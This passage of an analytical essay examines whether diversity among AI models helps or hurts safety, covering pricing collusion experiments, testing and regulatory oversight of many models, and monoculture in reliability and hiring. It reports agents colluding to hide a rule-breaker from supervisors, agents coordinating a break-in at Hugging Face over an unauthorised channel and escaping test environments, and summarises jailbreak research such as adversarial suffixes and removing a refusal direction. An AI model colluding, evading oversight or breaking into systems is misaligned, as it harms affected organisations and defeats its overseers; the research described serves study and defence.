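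Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the markets its models formed alone, and even that result is uncertain because its p-value rose from 0.017 to 0.117 when Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures. The price results are more encouraging for customers than the profit results. In all seven mixed markets, the average price was below the mean of the corresponding unmixed markets, though only slightly for Gemini and Claude. With one of each model, the average price was 1.41, compared with 2.08 for the unmixed markets. Part of that gap arises because four GPT agents drifted to prices so high that they lost customers and profit, which is bad for buyers but isn't successful collusion.

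When Gemini shared a market with Claude or DeepSeek, it kept prices high but gained least from them, because the other model priced slightly below it and took more of the sales. A regulator that punished only the price leader would therefore miss the firms that profited most.

Requiring sellers to use different models is therefore a weaker remedy for collusion than it sounds. Restricting access to rivals' data had a larger and more predictable effect in experiments by Keppo and colleagues, though they tested this with two sellers and one family of models. This restriction also limits the information that collusion depends on, whichever models the sellers use.

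Agents may also cooperate against the people who supervise them. Suppose two agents work on a task, one notices that the other has broken a rule, and either could report it. If "A" in the earlier example means staying silent, two copies of X both stay silent 81% of the time. Replacing one copy with Y lowers this to 18%. But two copies of Y both stay silent only 4% of the time, so the improvement comes from Y's willingness to report, not from the difference between the models.

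METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face over several days through a message board that nobody had authorised. The incident shows that agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not intend. It can't show whether the agents' similarity made this easier, because there was no comparable group of agents built on different models and these agents could talk to one another.

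Communication may remove much of the protection that diversity offers. Different defaults make it harder for agents to guess each other's intentions, but agents that can talk don't have to guess. They could agree on a plan as easily as X and Y could agree on option A, if each wants to take part. A mixed group would then be safer only if at least one member refused or reported the plan. No experiment described here compares mixed and identical groups that can talk freely and have a reason to hide something from a supervisor.

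These experiments also do not cover the ordinary case in which agents have different harnesses and work for owners with different interests. Most of the mixed-model games used small or cheap models, fixed rules and at most a few hundred rounds. A useful next experiment would let large populations of Qwen and GPT-4o agents settle on "her" and "his" separately, bring them together, and then add a committed minority. If the combined group split, or if a few agents could switch it to either word, diversity would create a problem that tests of each model alone could not reveal.

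## Testing and supervising many unlike models

The overseer of AI models may be a regulator, an independent laboratory, or the security team of a company that uses agents from several developers. Overseers have to find the models, test them, decide how far each result applies to other models and harnesses, trace incidents to their source, and get dangerous behaviour fixed. More developers mean more models to find and more companies to question. When models behave less alike, a test result for one is also a poorer guide to the others.

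### Finding the models

The largest models are the easiest to find, because developers advertise them and some developers now have to register. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026 for the developers of the most powerful models, who have until 1 January 2027 to register.

Nobody has a complete list of smaller AI models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 met its criteria for a notable model. Its counts also leave out post-trained variants, which overseers need to know about but which are hard to track. Models that a developer uses only internally may not appear on any public list.

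Having more developers adds to the work of testing and supervising models, even if all the models behave alike. The more the models' behaviour varies, the more serious it is to miss one. An overseer could safely ignore an unlisted fine-tune that behaved like its base model, but not one whose maker had removed the safeguards.

### Counting the tests

Suppose twelve developers each release four models a year, and people commonly run each model in five harnesses. That gives 12 × 4 × 5 = 240 configurations a year. A thirteenth developer would add 20, while a sixth harness would add 48, creating more work than two new developers. If three of the developers release open weights and each of their models has ten widely used fine-tunes, the fine-tunes would add another 3 × 4 × 10 × 5 = 600 configurations.

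How much this matters depends on the test. The coding test in which some agents went along with a user's false claim takes 18 short runs. Parikh puts its cost at about $2 per configuration, so testing all 240 configurations once would cost about $480. But suppose an expert needs two weeks to test thoroughly whether an agent can break into computer systems. Testing all 240 configurations for that one dangerous ability would take 480 weeks of work, or about eleven people working full-time for a year.

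Detecting rare behaviour also takes more runs. An agent that passes all 18 could still fail up to 15% of the time (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, the overseer needs about 3,000 runs per configuration. At Parikh's prices, this costs $333 per configuration, or $80,000 for all 240. A regulator can afford that, though someone still has to read the failures and decide what they mean. The number of configurations is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for tests that need experts, special equipment or access that only the developer can give.

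All these tests cover one agent at a time. The 240 configurations form 28,680 different pairs, and groups of agents can settle on a convention that their members show no sign of favouring beforehand. An overseer could not test every pair thoroughly, so it would have to choose the combinations that people use most or that could do the most harm.

### When a sample is enough

An overseer can rely on testing a sample when configurations behave alike or differ predictably. Parikh's questions with two reasonable answers show how much this varies by behaviour. When he ended a question with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than when he asked it neutrally, by 19.6 points on average. Testing any five would have revealed the direction of the effect for the other forty. When he ended it with "right?", the effect ranged from 32 points more agreement to 32 points less, so testing five models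 could have misled an overseer. Even then, two models released during the study fitted the trend towards resistance in newer models, so an overseer who knew a model's family and age could have made a reasonable guess at its response.

If moving to a given harness changed every model's failure rate by the same amount, the overseer could test all 48 models in one harness, test one of them in the other four, and calculate the remaining 188 results by addition. That would take 52 tests instead of 240. For example, if moving one model to a new harness raised its failure rate by 10 percentage points, a model that failed 5% of the time in the old harness would fail 15% of the time in the new one.

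The calculation could go wrong because the same harness can affect models differently. A harness that tells agents to report conflicts with the documentation may greatly improve an agent that usually stays silent, but it can't improve one that always reports them. Adding a tool to a harness will change the behaviour only of models that can use it. The calculation can help an overseer decide what to test first, but a dangerous combination of model and harness still needs its own test.

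Random sampling works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If *k* of the 240 configurations have a fault and the overseer tests *n* of them at random, the chance of missing it altogether is

P(miss) = C(240 − *k*, *n*) / C(240, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose the overseer tests 24. If 24 configurations have the fault, the chance of missing it is only 7%. If just one has it, the chance is 90%. A sample is therefore fine for estimating how often agents flatter their users, but not for establishing that no agent will help with a weapon.

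Knowing where a fault comes from can make a small sample much more effective. If one developer's training data has put the fault in all 20 of that developer's configurations, testing one configuration from each of the twelve developers will find it. This shortcut no longer works when releases from the same developer differ, as successive Claude models do in their one-word answers.

A result in one language may also not hold in another. Parikh asked models for a word in 44 languages, and they favoured "serendipity" only in English. They preferred "peace" in Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic and "cat" in Japanese and Polish. This difference is harmless in itself, but it is a reason to repeat safety tests in the languages people use.

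### Whether safety research carries over

Some people who worry about advanced AI think it is lucky that most leading developers use the transformer design and train it in much the same way, because safety researchers can concentrate on one kind of system. The similarity matters most for *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, because a tool made for transformers may need rebuilding for another design. If half the developers switched, researchers would have to divide their time between two designs or neglect half the models. Diversity could then slow safety research even if no individual model became more dangerous.

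This argument is stronger for methods than for findings. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models. The researchers compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a pattern that separated the two. Removing this pattern made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The same procedure worked on all 13 models, but the researchers had to find the pattern separately in each.

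Individual parts of models match less well. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five models that had the same design but started training from different random values. Only 1–5% of their neurons, the small units that make up the network, consistently responded to the same inputs across models. The models may still do the same things with different neurons, but someone who found a neuron linked to deception in one model could not assume that another had a counterpart.

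Attacks on safeguards also transfer unevenly between models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found strings of near-nonsense text that made small open-weight models answer harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. The open models' failures were a useful warning about the OpenAI and Google models, but Claude's resistance would not have justified trusting the other models.

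All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The studies do suggest that researchers have to repeat a known procedure when a new developer uses a familiar design, which is tedious but manageable, and may have to invent a procedure when the design is new. Researchers also need a model's weights to study its internal activity, so outsiders can do this with open-weight models but usually have to rely on the developer for closed ones. Outsiders might therefore find similar but closed models harder to study than more varied models with open weights.

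### Tracing an incident and correcting the fault

After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. Both investigations were large, though each covered only one developer's agents.

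Suppose agents from three developers take part in a break-in, and one of them runs on a fine-tuned open-weight model. An investigator has to obtain records from several companies, which may log different things. The fine-tuned agent's fault could come from the base model, the fine-tuning, the harness or the user's instructions. The investigator can separate these by repeating the task and changing one of them at a time. If the agent misbehaves in every harness but stops when the original base model replaces the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. These tests are harder if the developer has since updated the model and nobody can run the old version.

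European regulators have had trouble tracking incidents even at a few companies. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that Brussels had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. On 6 November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

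Once the overseer knows the cause of a fault, the developer of a hosted model can correct it for everyone at once. A fault in an open-weight model is much harder to remove. If the IBM base model with 146 known derivatives had a fault, the makers of all 146 might have to repair their own versions, and some of them would have lost interest or gone out of business. A student model distilled from a faulty teacher might have the same fault, but nobody would know to contact its developer.

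The Commission has the strongest formal powers to demand a correction. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could order developers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall can end a hosted service in Europe, but it cannot stop people using open-weight copies. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi pointed out the same gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the United States Congress in July that would require large companies to be able to shut down the models they host.

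### Which developers the law covers

Legislators shorten the overseer's list by setting thresholds. The main ones use training compute, and the American state laws also use revenue:

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue for the heaviest duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million | In force since January |
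| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Modelled on California and New York | Modelled on California and New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The law presumes that a model above the EU figure poses a "systemic risk". Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

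Nobody has settled whether the EU law covers incidents during testing. The law generally exempts research and tests before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers think it doesn't apply to the break-ins. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that it does apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the European market. If the official is wrong, the Commission would have less power over a developer's most advanced models than over those already on sale.

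In New York, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, must also register, publish a safety framework and submit regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Only large developers can be fined for late or missing documents. A start-up with a very powerful model and little revenue therefore has fewer duties and less risk of a fine. Because the threshold applies to revenue from the previous calendar year, a developer whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $5 billion in 2027 doesn't count as large until 2028.

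The New York State Senate's text counts both the original training compute and the developer's own later fine-tuning toward the threshold. A developer that pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning passes it. A company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10²² does not become a frontier developer, because it hasn't used enough compute itself. It could remove the model's safeguards without taking on any of the law's duties. The law also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

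The EU takes a similar approach to modified models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

Capable models can also fall below the thresholds if their developers use compute efficiently, as DeepSeek seems to have done with R1. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first.

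This gap will grow if the thresholds stay fixed. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today to give real help with a weapon, and better algorithms cut that requirement to a third each year. After three years, a model would need 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The number of models above the thresholds also keeps rising, and Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to cope with many more of them or raise the thresholds. Raising them would reduce the workload but leave out even more of the capable models.

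The thresholds also leave out most small and specialised models, whose ordinary answers vary most. This is defensible as long as only large models can cause a catastrophe, but much less so for ordinary harms such as bad advice or concealed mistakes.

Developers above the thresholds face several overlapping sets of rules. New York requires a report within 72 hours of discovering a serious incident, while California allows 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its sponsors first proposed to stop states from adding duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting, but a revised outline in November would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband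 Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). A single federal standard would give developers one set of forms, but it wouldn't cover fine-tuners or developers of smaller models.

### Sharing the work

Overseers can save much effort by running tests once and publishing the results. If 100 hospitals each test the same ten configurations, they run 1,000 tests when ten could have been enough. Parikh's tests are a small example. He sends every model the same questions and publishes the transcripts and scores. Most of the tests that don't involve agents cost a few cents per model, so an overseer could rerun them after every release.

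A fixed public test loses value over time, because its questions may enter later models' training data. Parikh recommends adding new situations to the old ones. He also warns that developers change models without notice, so a result may not describe the model people are using a month later. His tests use a single wording for each behaviour, which is risky because replacing "right?" with "maybe?" can reverse a result.

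Third-party evaluators can do the harder tests, and may get access that a developer would refuse to a rival. The EU already requires outside experts to test the most capable models. New York has launched an evaluation centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will also help the state review developers' safety frameworks. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the requirement starts in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large.

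The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework, which is different from testing every configuration of its models. Two developers could both pass with frameworks that tolerate different risks. Evaluators can also cause accidents. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen included independent evaluators among the organisations whose agents she said had escaped control. Each new evaluator with access to powerful models therefore needs secure facilities, which limits how quickly the number of evaluators can grow.

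Incident reports show overseers what their tests have missed, but New York's definition of a serious incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met any of these conditions.

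The reports are also exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. The state may pass them to other government bodies. Its public summaries, which start in 2028, will combine incidents without identifying the companies. This confidentiality protects trade secrets and may encourage candour, but a hospital won't learn from a summary whether the agent it uses was involved in an incident. New York and the EU both accept reports from outsiders, who may notice problems that a developer has missed.

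Governments could also place duties on the few companies that host models or supply chips. A site such as Hugging Face could require uploaders to declare which model they started from, and warn everyone who had downloaded a faulty base. Cloud companies could report very large training runs. Neither measure would cover copies shared privately or fine-tunes that need only a few chips, and knowing how much compute a customer used doesn't reveal how its model behaves. New York does not treat companies that only host other developers' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the debate over chips in Congress that month was about stricter export controls. These controls affect who can train a model,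 but they don't help an overseer test one.

Having many developers helps oversight in one respect, because rivals and outside researchers can expose each other's faults. Anthropic appears to have reviewed its own test runs because of OpenAI's incident, and found break-ins that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Comparing models also shows what current technology allows. Some coding agents always point out when a user's claim is mistaken, so customers and regulators can ask why others go along with it. Rivals have a commercial reason to choose tests that make their own models look good, so these comparisons work best when they publish the test and the transcripts, and someone with no model to sell can repeat the test.

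## When diversity makes AI systems more or less resilient

Take five models that each have a 10% chance of failing badly in a given year. Whether it is better for them to fail independently or all together depends on how many have to fail before anyone comes to serious harm:

| Failures needed for serious harm | Example | Independent failures | Partly shared failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
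| Any one of the five | A release that helps someone make a biological weapon | 41% | 35% | 10% |
| At least three | A panel of reviewers that decides by majority vote | 0.86% | 2.7% | 10% |
| All five | A hospital service with four backups | 0.001% | 2.0% | 10% |

Each of the five models fails 10% of the time, whether or not failures are shared. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one model fails is 1 − 0.9⁵ and the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵. The column for partly shared failures is based on an assumed 20% chance that a common cause makes all five models fail or succeed together. Otherwise, they fail independently.

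Independence makes a dangerous release more likely, for the same reason that a breach becomes more likely as more developers join a norm. But it makes the panel and the backups safer, because one model can succeed where another fails, which ecologists would call response diversity.

A few shared failures lower the chance of a dangerous release only from 41% to 35%, but make a total failure of the hospital service about 2,000 times as likely. Models that mostly differ but share a few serious flaws therefore carry almost as much risk of a dangerous release as independent models, and are much less reliable as backups for one another.

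Failures average one every two years in every case, and diversity only changes whether they happen together. If each failure just sets one clinic back a day's work, the average loss is the same whether or not the models are alike. Diversity affects the average loss when a fifth failure does much more harm than the first, as when the systems back each other up, or much less, as when one release is already catastrophic.

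Voting also helps only if the reviewers are usually right. If a question is so misleading that each of five independent reviewers has a 60% chance of getting it wrong, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single reviewer.

Using several models instead of one can make some harms more likely and others less likely. Suppose a hospital gives five assistants access to patient records, and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking them and a 1% chance of breaking down. If failures are independent, using five assistants instead of one raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 4.9%, but lowers the chance that every assistant breaks down from 1% to one in ten billion. The hospital could keep most of this benefit and avoid much of the extra risk by giving the spare assistants access only when the main one breaks down.

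### Whether it helps that the leading developers are alike

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think that similarity among the leading developers does more than make safety research easier. Similar developers are likely to be dangerous or safe together, which leaves fewer separate chances of catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

1. One sufficiently dangerous system is enough to cause extinction, whoever builds it.
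2. How dangerous a system is depends mainly on its design, meaning its architecture, training data, training objective and intended use.
3. The leading developers use nearly the same design, so their systems are either all dangerous enough or all safe.
4. A developer that used a different design would be about as likely to build a dangerous system as the others are.

If each design has a 10% chance of being fatal, four developers create a 10% risk between them if they share one design and a 34% risk if each uses a different one. By this argument, secrecy is a danger because it lets developers' designs diverge, and a developer that is behind the leaders but has an unusual design may add more risk than a leader with the same design as everyone else.

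The premise about design is only partly right, because developers that use the same architecture can still differ in how carefully they test a model, secure it and respond to warnings. Each developer adds its own chance of a fatal mistake, and sharing an architecture doesn't make those mistakes happen together.

A shared fault may also do more harm than a fault in one design. If every leading model has the same weakness, it can affect banks, hospitals and the security teams that protect them at the same time, and nobody has an unaffected model to help with repairs. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Each break-in added to the damage because people survived them all, whereas the others would have made no difference if one had been enough to end the world.

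For extinction, the size of the fault matters less than its probability. With the numbers above, four different designs would be safer only if the common design were more than three times as likely to be fatal as each alternative. That could happen if uniformity kept developers from noticing a flaw that comparing designs would reveal. But the common design gets the most scrutiny, which should make it less dangerous.

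The assumption that one flawed system is enough to cause extinction leaves no time to recover. People might have time if every fatal design first caused a serious accident that they survived. If four designs were in use, they might switch to another and withdraw the flawed one in time in 95% of cases, compared with 50% if everything depended on one design. The risk of extinction would then be 2% with four designs and 5% with one, so diversity would be safer. But if people with alternatives withdrew a flawed design in time in less than about 87% of cases, the single design would be safer again.

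The argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) relies on this kind of recovery. Konwinski wants a publicly and privately funded research commons that gives outsiders access to frontier models, and argues that fields such as aviation became safer because many people could find and correct mistakes. People could learn from plane crashes because each one killed a limited number of people. The analogy therefore works for most AI failures, but not for one that kills everyone.

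Another reply is that several unrelated systems give people possible allies. People who couldn't defeat a hostile system alone might still decide the outcome of a conflict between it and a friendly system of similar strength. But the friendly system would have to exist at the right time and stay friendly, so this is a weak reason to encourage more designs. The argument for similarity is therefore strongest for a catastrophe caused without warning by a design flaw. It gives little reason to want similar models in a review panel or a hospital.

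### Programs written independently

Engineers tried to build reliable systems out of diverse parts long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams independently write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. With only two versions, a disagreement leaves no majority, so the system needs a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson give two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The Airbus A310's wing-flap control disconnected if its two programs disagreed for long enough, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

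In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment that tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities, who were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

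The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But as many as eight failed on the same test. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), two or more versions failed on 1,255 tests, compared with the 127 expected if failures had been independent. The students had also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which suggests that difficulty caused many of the shared failures. Difficulty may also cause shared failures when language models take exams.

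*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It used the original specification with five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

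Using different programming languages made almost no difference. Shape of Code counted the tests that at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Across all languages, only 429 tests had two or more failing programs, so at least 416 tests must appear in all three counts. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a clearer specification might help more than another language.

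Ron and colleagues found that voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible teams of three, the average number of failures in a million tests was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. Teams of programs that failed independently at the same rates would have averaged less than one. About two-thirds of the teams never failed, while the rest averaged about 416 failures, roughly as many as a single program. A user who picks three programs without knowing their faults will probably get one of the teams that never failed, but has a substantial chance of gaining little or nothing.

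Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether the same holds for a wider range of problems. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They then measured how much of the possible benefit a vote delivers:

effectiveness = (*R*_vote − *R̄*) / (*R*_ind − *R̄*),

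where *R̄* is the average chance that one program solves a problem completely, *R*_vote is the chance that the majority does, and *R*_ind is what that chance would be if failures were independent. A value of 1 means that voting helps as much as it would with independent programs, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all.

Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 0.88 to 0.91, an effectiveness of 0.44. Teams of three scored 0.43, so adding two programs brought the teams barely closer to independence. Teams whose programs all came from one model scored below 0.3. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues also read some of the faulty code and found that programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

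The calculation treats all tests of a program as equally hard, so some of the shortfall may come from differences in difficulty rather than similarity between the models. These problems also have one correct answer that a computer can check, which makes voting much easier than it would be for a research report or medical advice.

### When agreement misleads

People usually trust an answer more when several reviewers agree on it. The Australian research organisation Gradient Institute warns in *Scaling Sameness* (2026) that this trust can be misplaced in systems of similar AI agents. It calls the failure *monoculture collapse*. One unusual situation or malicious input can mislead every agent in the same way, and the people supervising them see only confident agreement.

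Suppose five reviewers each have a 90% chance of judging a piece of work correctly, and all five approve it. If their mistakes are independent and good and bad work are equally common, the chance that all five are wrong is about one in 59,000. That chance rises to 3% with the partly shared failures in the table and to 10% with identical failures, which is the same as for a single reviewer, although five approvals look much more convincing.

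Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign when a situation is new or ambiguous. This is hard to apply, because good reviewers also agree when the answer is clear. A better test is to plant known errors in the work and count how many of them all the reviewers miss. If each of five reviewers misses 10% of the errors and all five miss the same 8%, using five reviewers instead of one adds very little, since it only reduces the share of missed errors from 10% to 8%.

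Planting errors for reviewers to catch can show that the reviewers are too similar, but can't easily show that they are independent enough for a critical system. An operator would need about 300,000 trials without a joint failure to establish with 95% confidence that five reviewers fail together less than 0.001% of the time. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers cannot justify assuming independence by experiment when a system has to be extremely reliable. Multiplying the failure rates of separate models relies on that assumption, so it is a poor way to prove that such a system is safe.

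Attackers search for inputs that fool a model, and inputs that fool one model can also fool others. Reviewers that rarely fail together on ordinary work may therefore fail together often when someone is trying to fool them.

### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

Sameness can make decisions worse even when nothing breaks and nobody attacks. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

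If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it instead used its own recruiter, who ranks the candidates independently, it would probably get that recruiter's first choice. Under several common models of ranking errors, when two equally accurate rankings put different people first, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second firm therefore does better with its own recruiter, provided that the recruiter isn't much less accurate than the algorithm.

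The firms may both choose the algorithm all the same. Suppose their hires are worth the following amounts on average:

| Position and method | Value of the hire |
|---|---|
| Hires first, using the algorithm | 10 |
| Hires first, using its recruiter | 9 |
| Hires second, both firms using the algorithm | 6 |
| Hires second with its recruiter, after a rival using the algorithm | 6.5 |
| Hires second with the algorithm, after a rival using its recruiter | 8 |
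| Hires second, both firms using their recruiters | 7.5 |

Each firm has an even chance of going first. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm averages 8 with the algorithm and 7.75 with its recruiter. If its rival uses a recruiter, the firm averages 9 with the algorithm and 8.25 with its own recruiter. The algorithm is better in both cases, so both firms adopt it and average 8, although they would have averaged 8.25 if both had used recruiters. This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each firm gains from the algorithm's accuracy but ignores the harm to its rival, which more often finds the best candidate already hired.

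Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such cases exist under broad conditions, but the losses they calculate are modest. In one example with two firms, total value is about 4% lower with the algorithm than with recruiters. In another with three firms, each firm averages 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. If the algorithm is accurate enough, everyone gains from it. In one standard model of ranking, independent opinions have no advantage, and firms do best with the most accurate ranking available.

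*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the loss also has a limit. With any number of firms and sources of advice, if every firm chooses its source selfishly, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best combination of sources would achieve. The proof concerns the people whom firms would have hired under the best combination. If earlier firms have already hired those who account for half the value, the selfish outcome includes that value. If not, at least half the value was still available, and firms would have switched sources to get it unless they were already doing about as well.

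The result assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Kleinberg and colleagues find it reassuring because the limit stays the same however many firms there are. But losing half of a market's value would still be serious, so the small losses in the worked examples are more reassuring than the limit itself.

### Who gains when firms use the same algorithm

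In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) study a larger market in which applicants also prefer some firms to others. Every applicant has a true value, and firms see that value plus a random error. The error is the same for all firms in a monoculture and independent for each firm in what Peng and Garg call a *polyculture*. Firms make offers to everyone whose score is above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

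Polyculture is better for the firms than a shared algorithm. An applicant needs only one firm to score them above the cutoff, so their highest score decides whether they are hired. When there are many firms and very large errors are rare enough, these highest scores rank applicants almost perfectly. The firms together then hire nearly all the best people, even though each firm judges badly and none shares what it knows. A shared algorithm can't produce this effect, because every firm makes the same mistake about the same person.

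Applicants do better on average in the monoculture. Anyone who scores above the cutoff at one firm does so at all of them, and can take the job they like most. In the polyculture, a successful applicant often has offers from only a few firms and has to choose among them. But a strong applicant is more likely to get no job in the monoculture, because one bad scoring error shuts them out everywhere. Someone who badly needs any job might therefore prefer the polyculture, while someone with savings might prefer the monoculture for its better chance of a first choice.

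In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 75% of applicants got no interview when employers used a single model. However, one person can take up many interviews but only one job. Because the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people are hired whether or not employers share a model. Sharing a model may therefore affect who is left out more than it affects the number of people left out.

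Peng and Garg also find that people who send many applications gain much more in a polyculture, since each application is another chance of a lucky score. If poorer applicants can afford fewer applications, independent evaluation may favour the rich. But the model leaves out algorithms that are biased against a particular group. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Picking on the Same Person* that firms using different systems may still all reject the same people, because those systems share datasets or models.

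In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with only one dataset can reduce this risk. They consider yes-or-no decisions and measure the chance that all *k* models are wrong about the same person. Errors can come from chance events in training, such as random starting values, or from gaps in the data. Retraining with new random values can fix the first kind of error but can't do much about the second, because every model trained on that data lacks the same information.

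Suppose 1% of people belong to a group whose members the models can recognise as qualified only if the training data includes an example from the group. The chance that a dataset of *n* people has no such example is (1 − 0.01)ⁿ, or 37% for 100 people and 5% for 300. If the example is missing, twenty models trained on the dataset may all reject a qualified member of the group. Collecting more data would help more than training additional models on the same dataset, which would not help at all.

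Where chance is the problem, Cohen and colleagues show that retraining can work if the method is stable. Let *q* be the chance that one model is wrong about a person. Let *ρ* be the largest chance that two models disagree about that person when they start from the same random values but learn from different datasets. If *q* is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √*ρ* of datasets,

P(all *k* models are wrong) ≤ (2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ.

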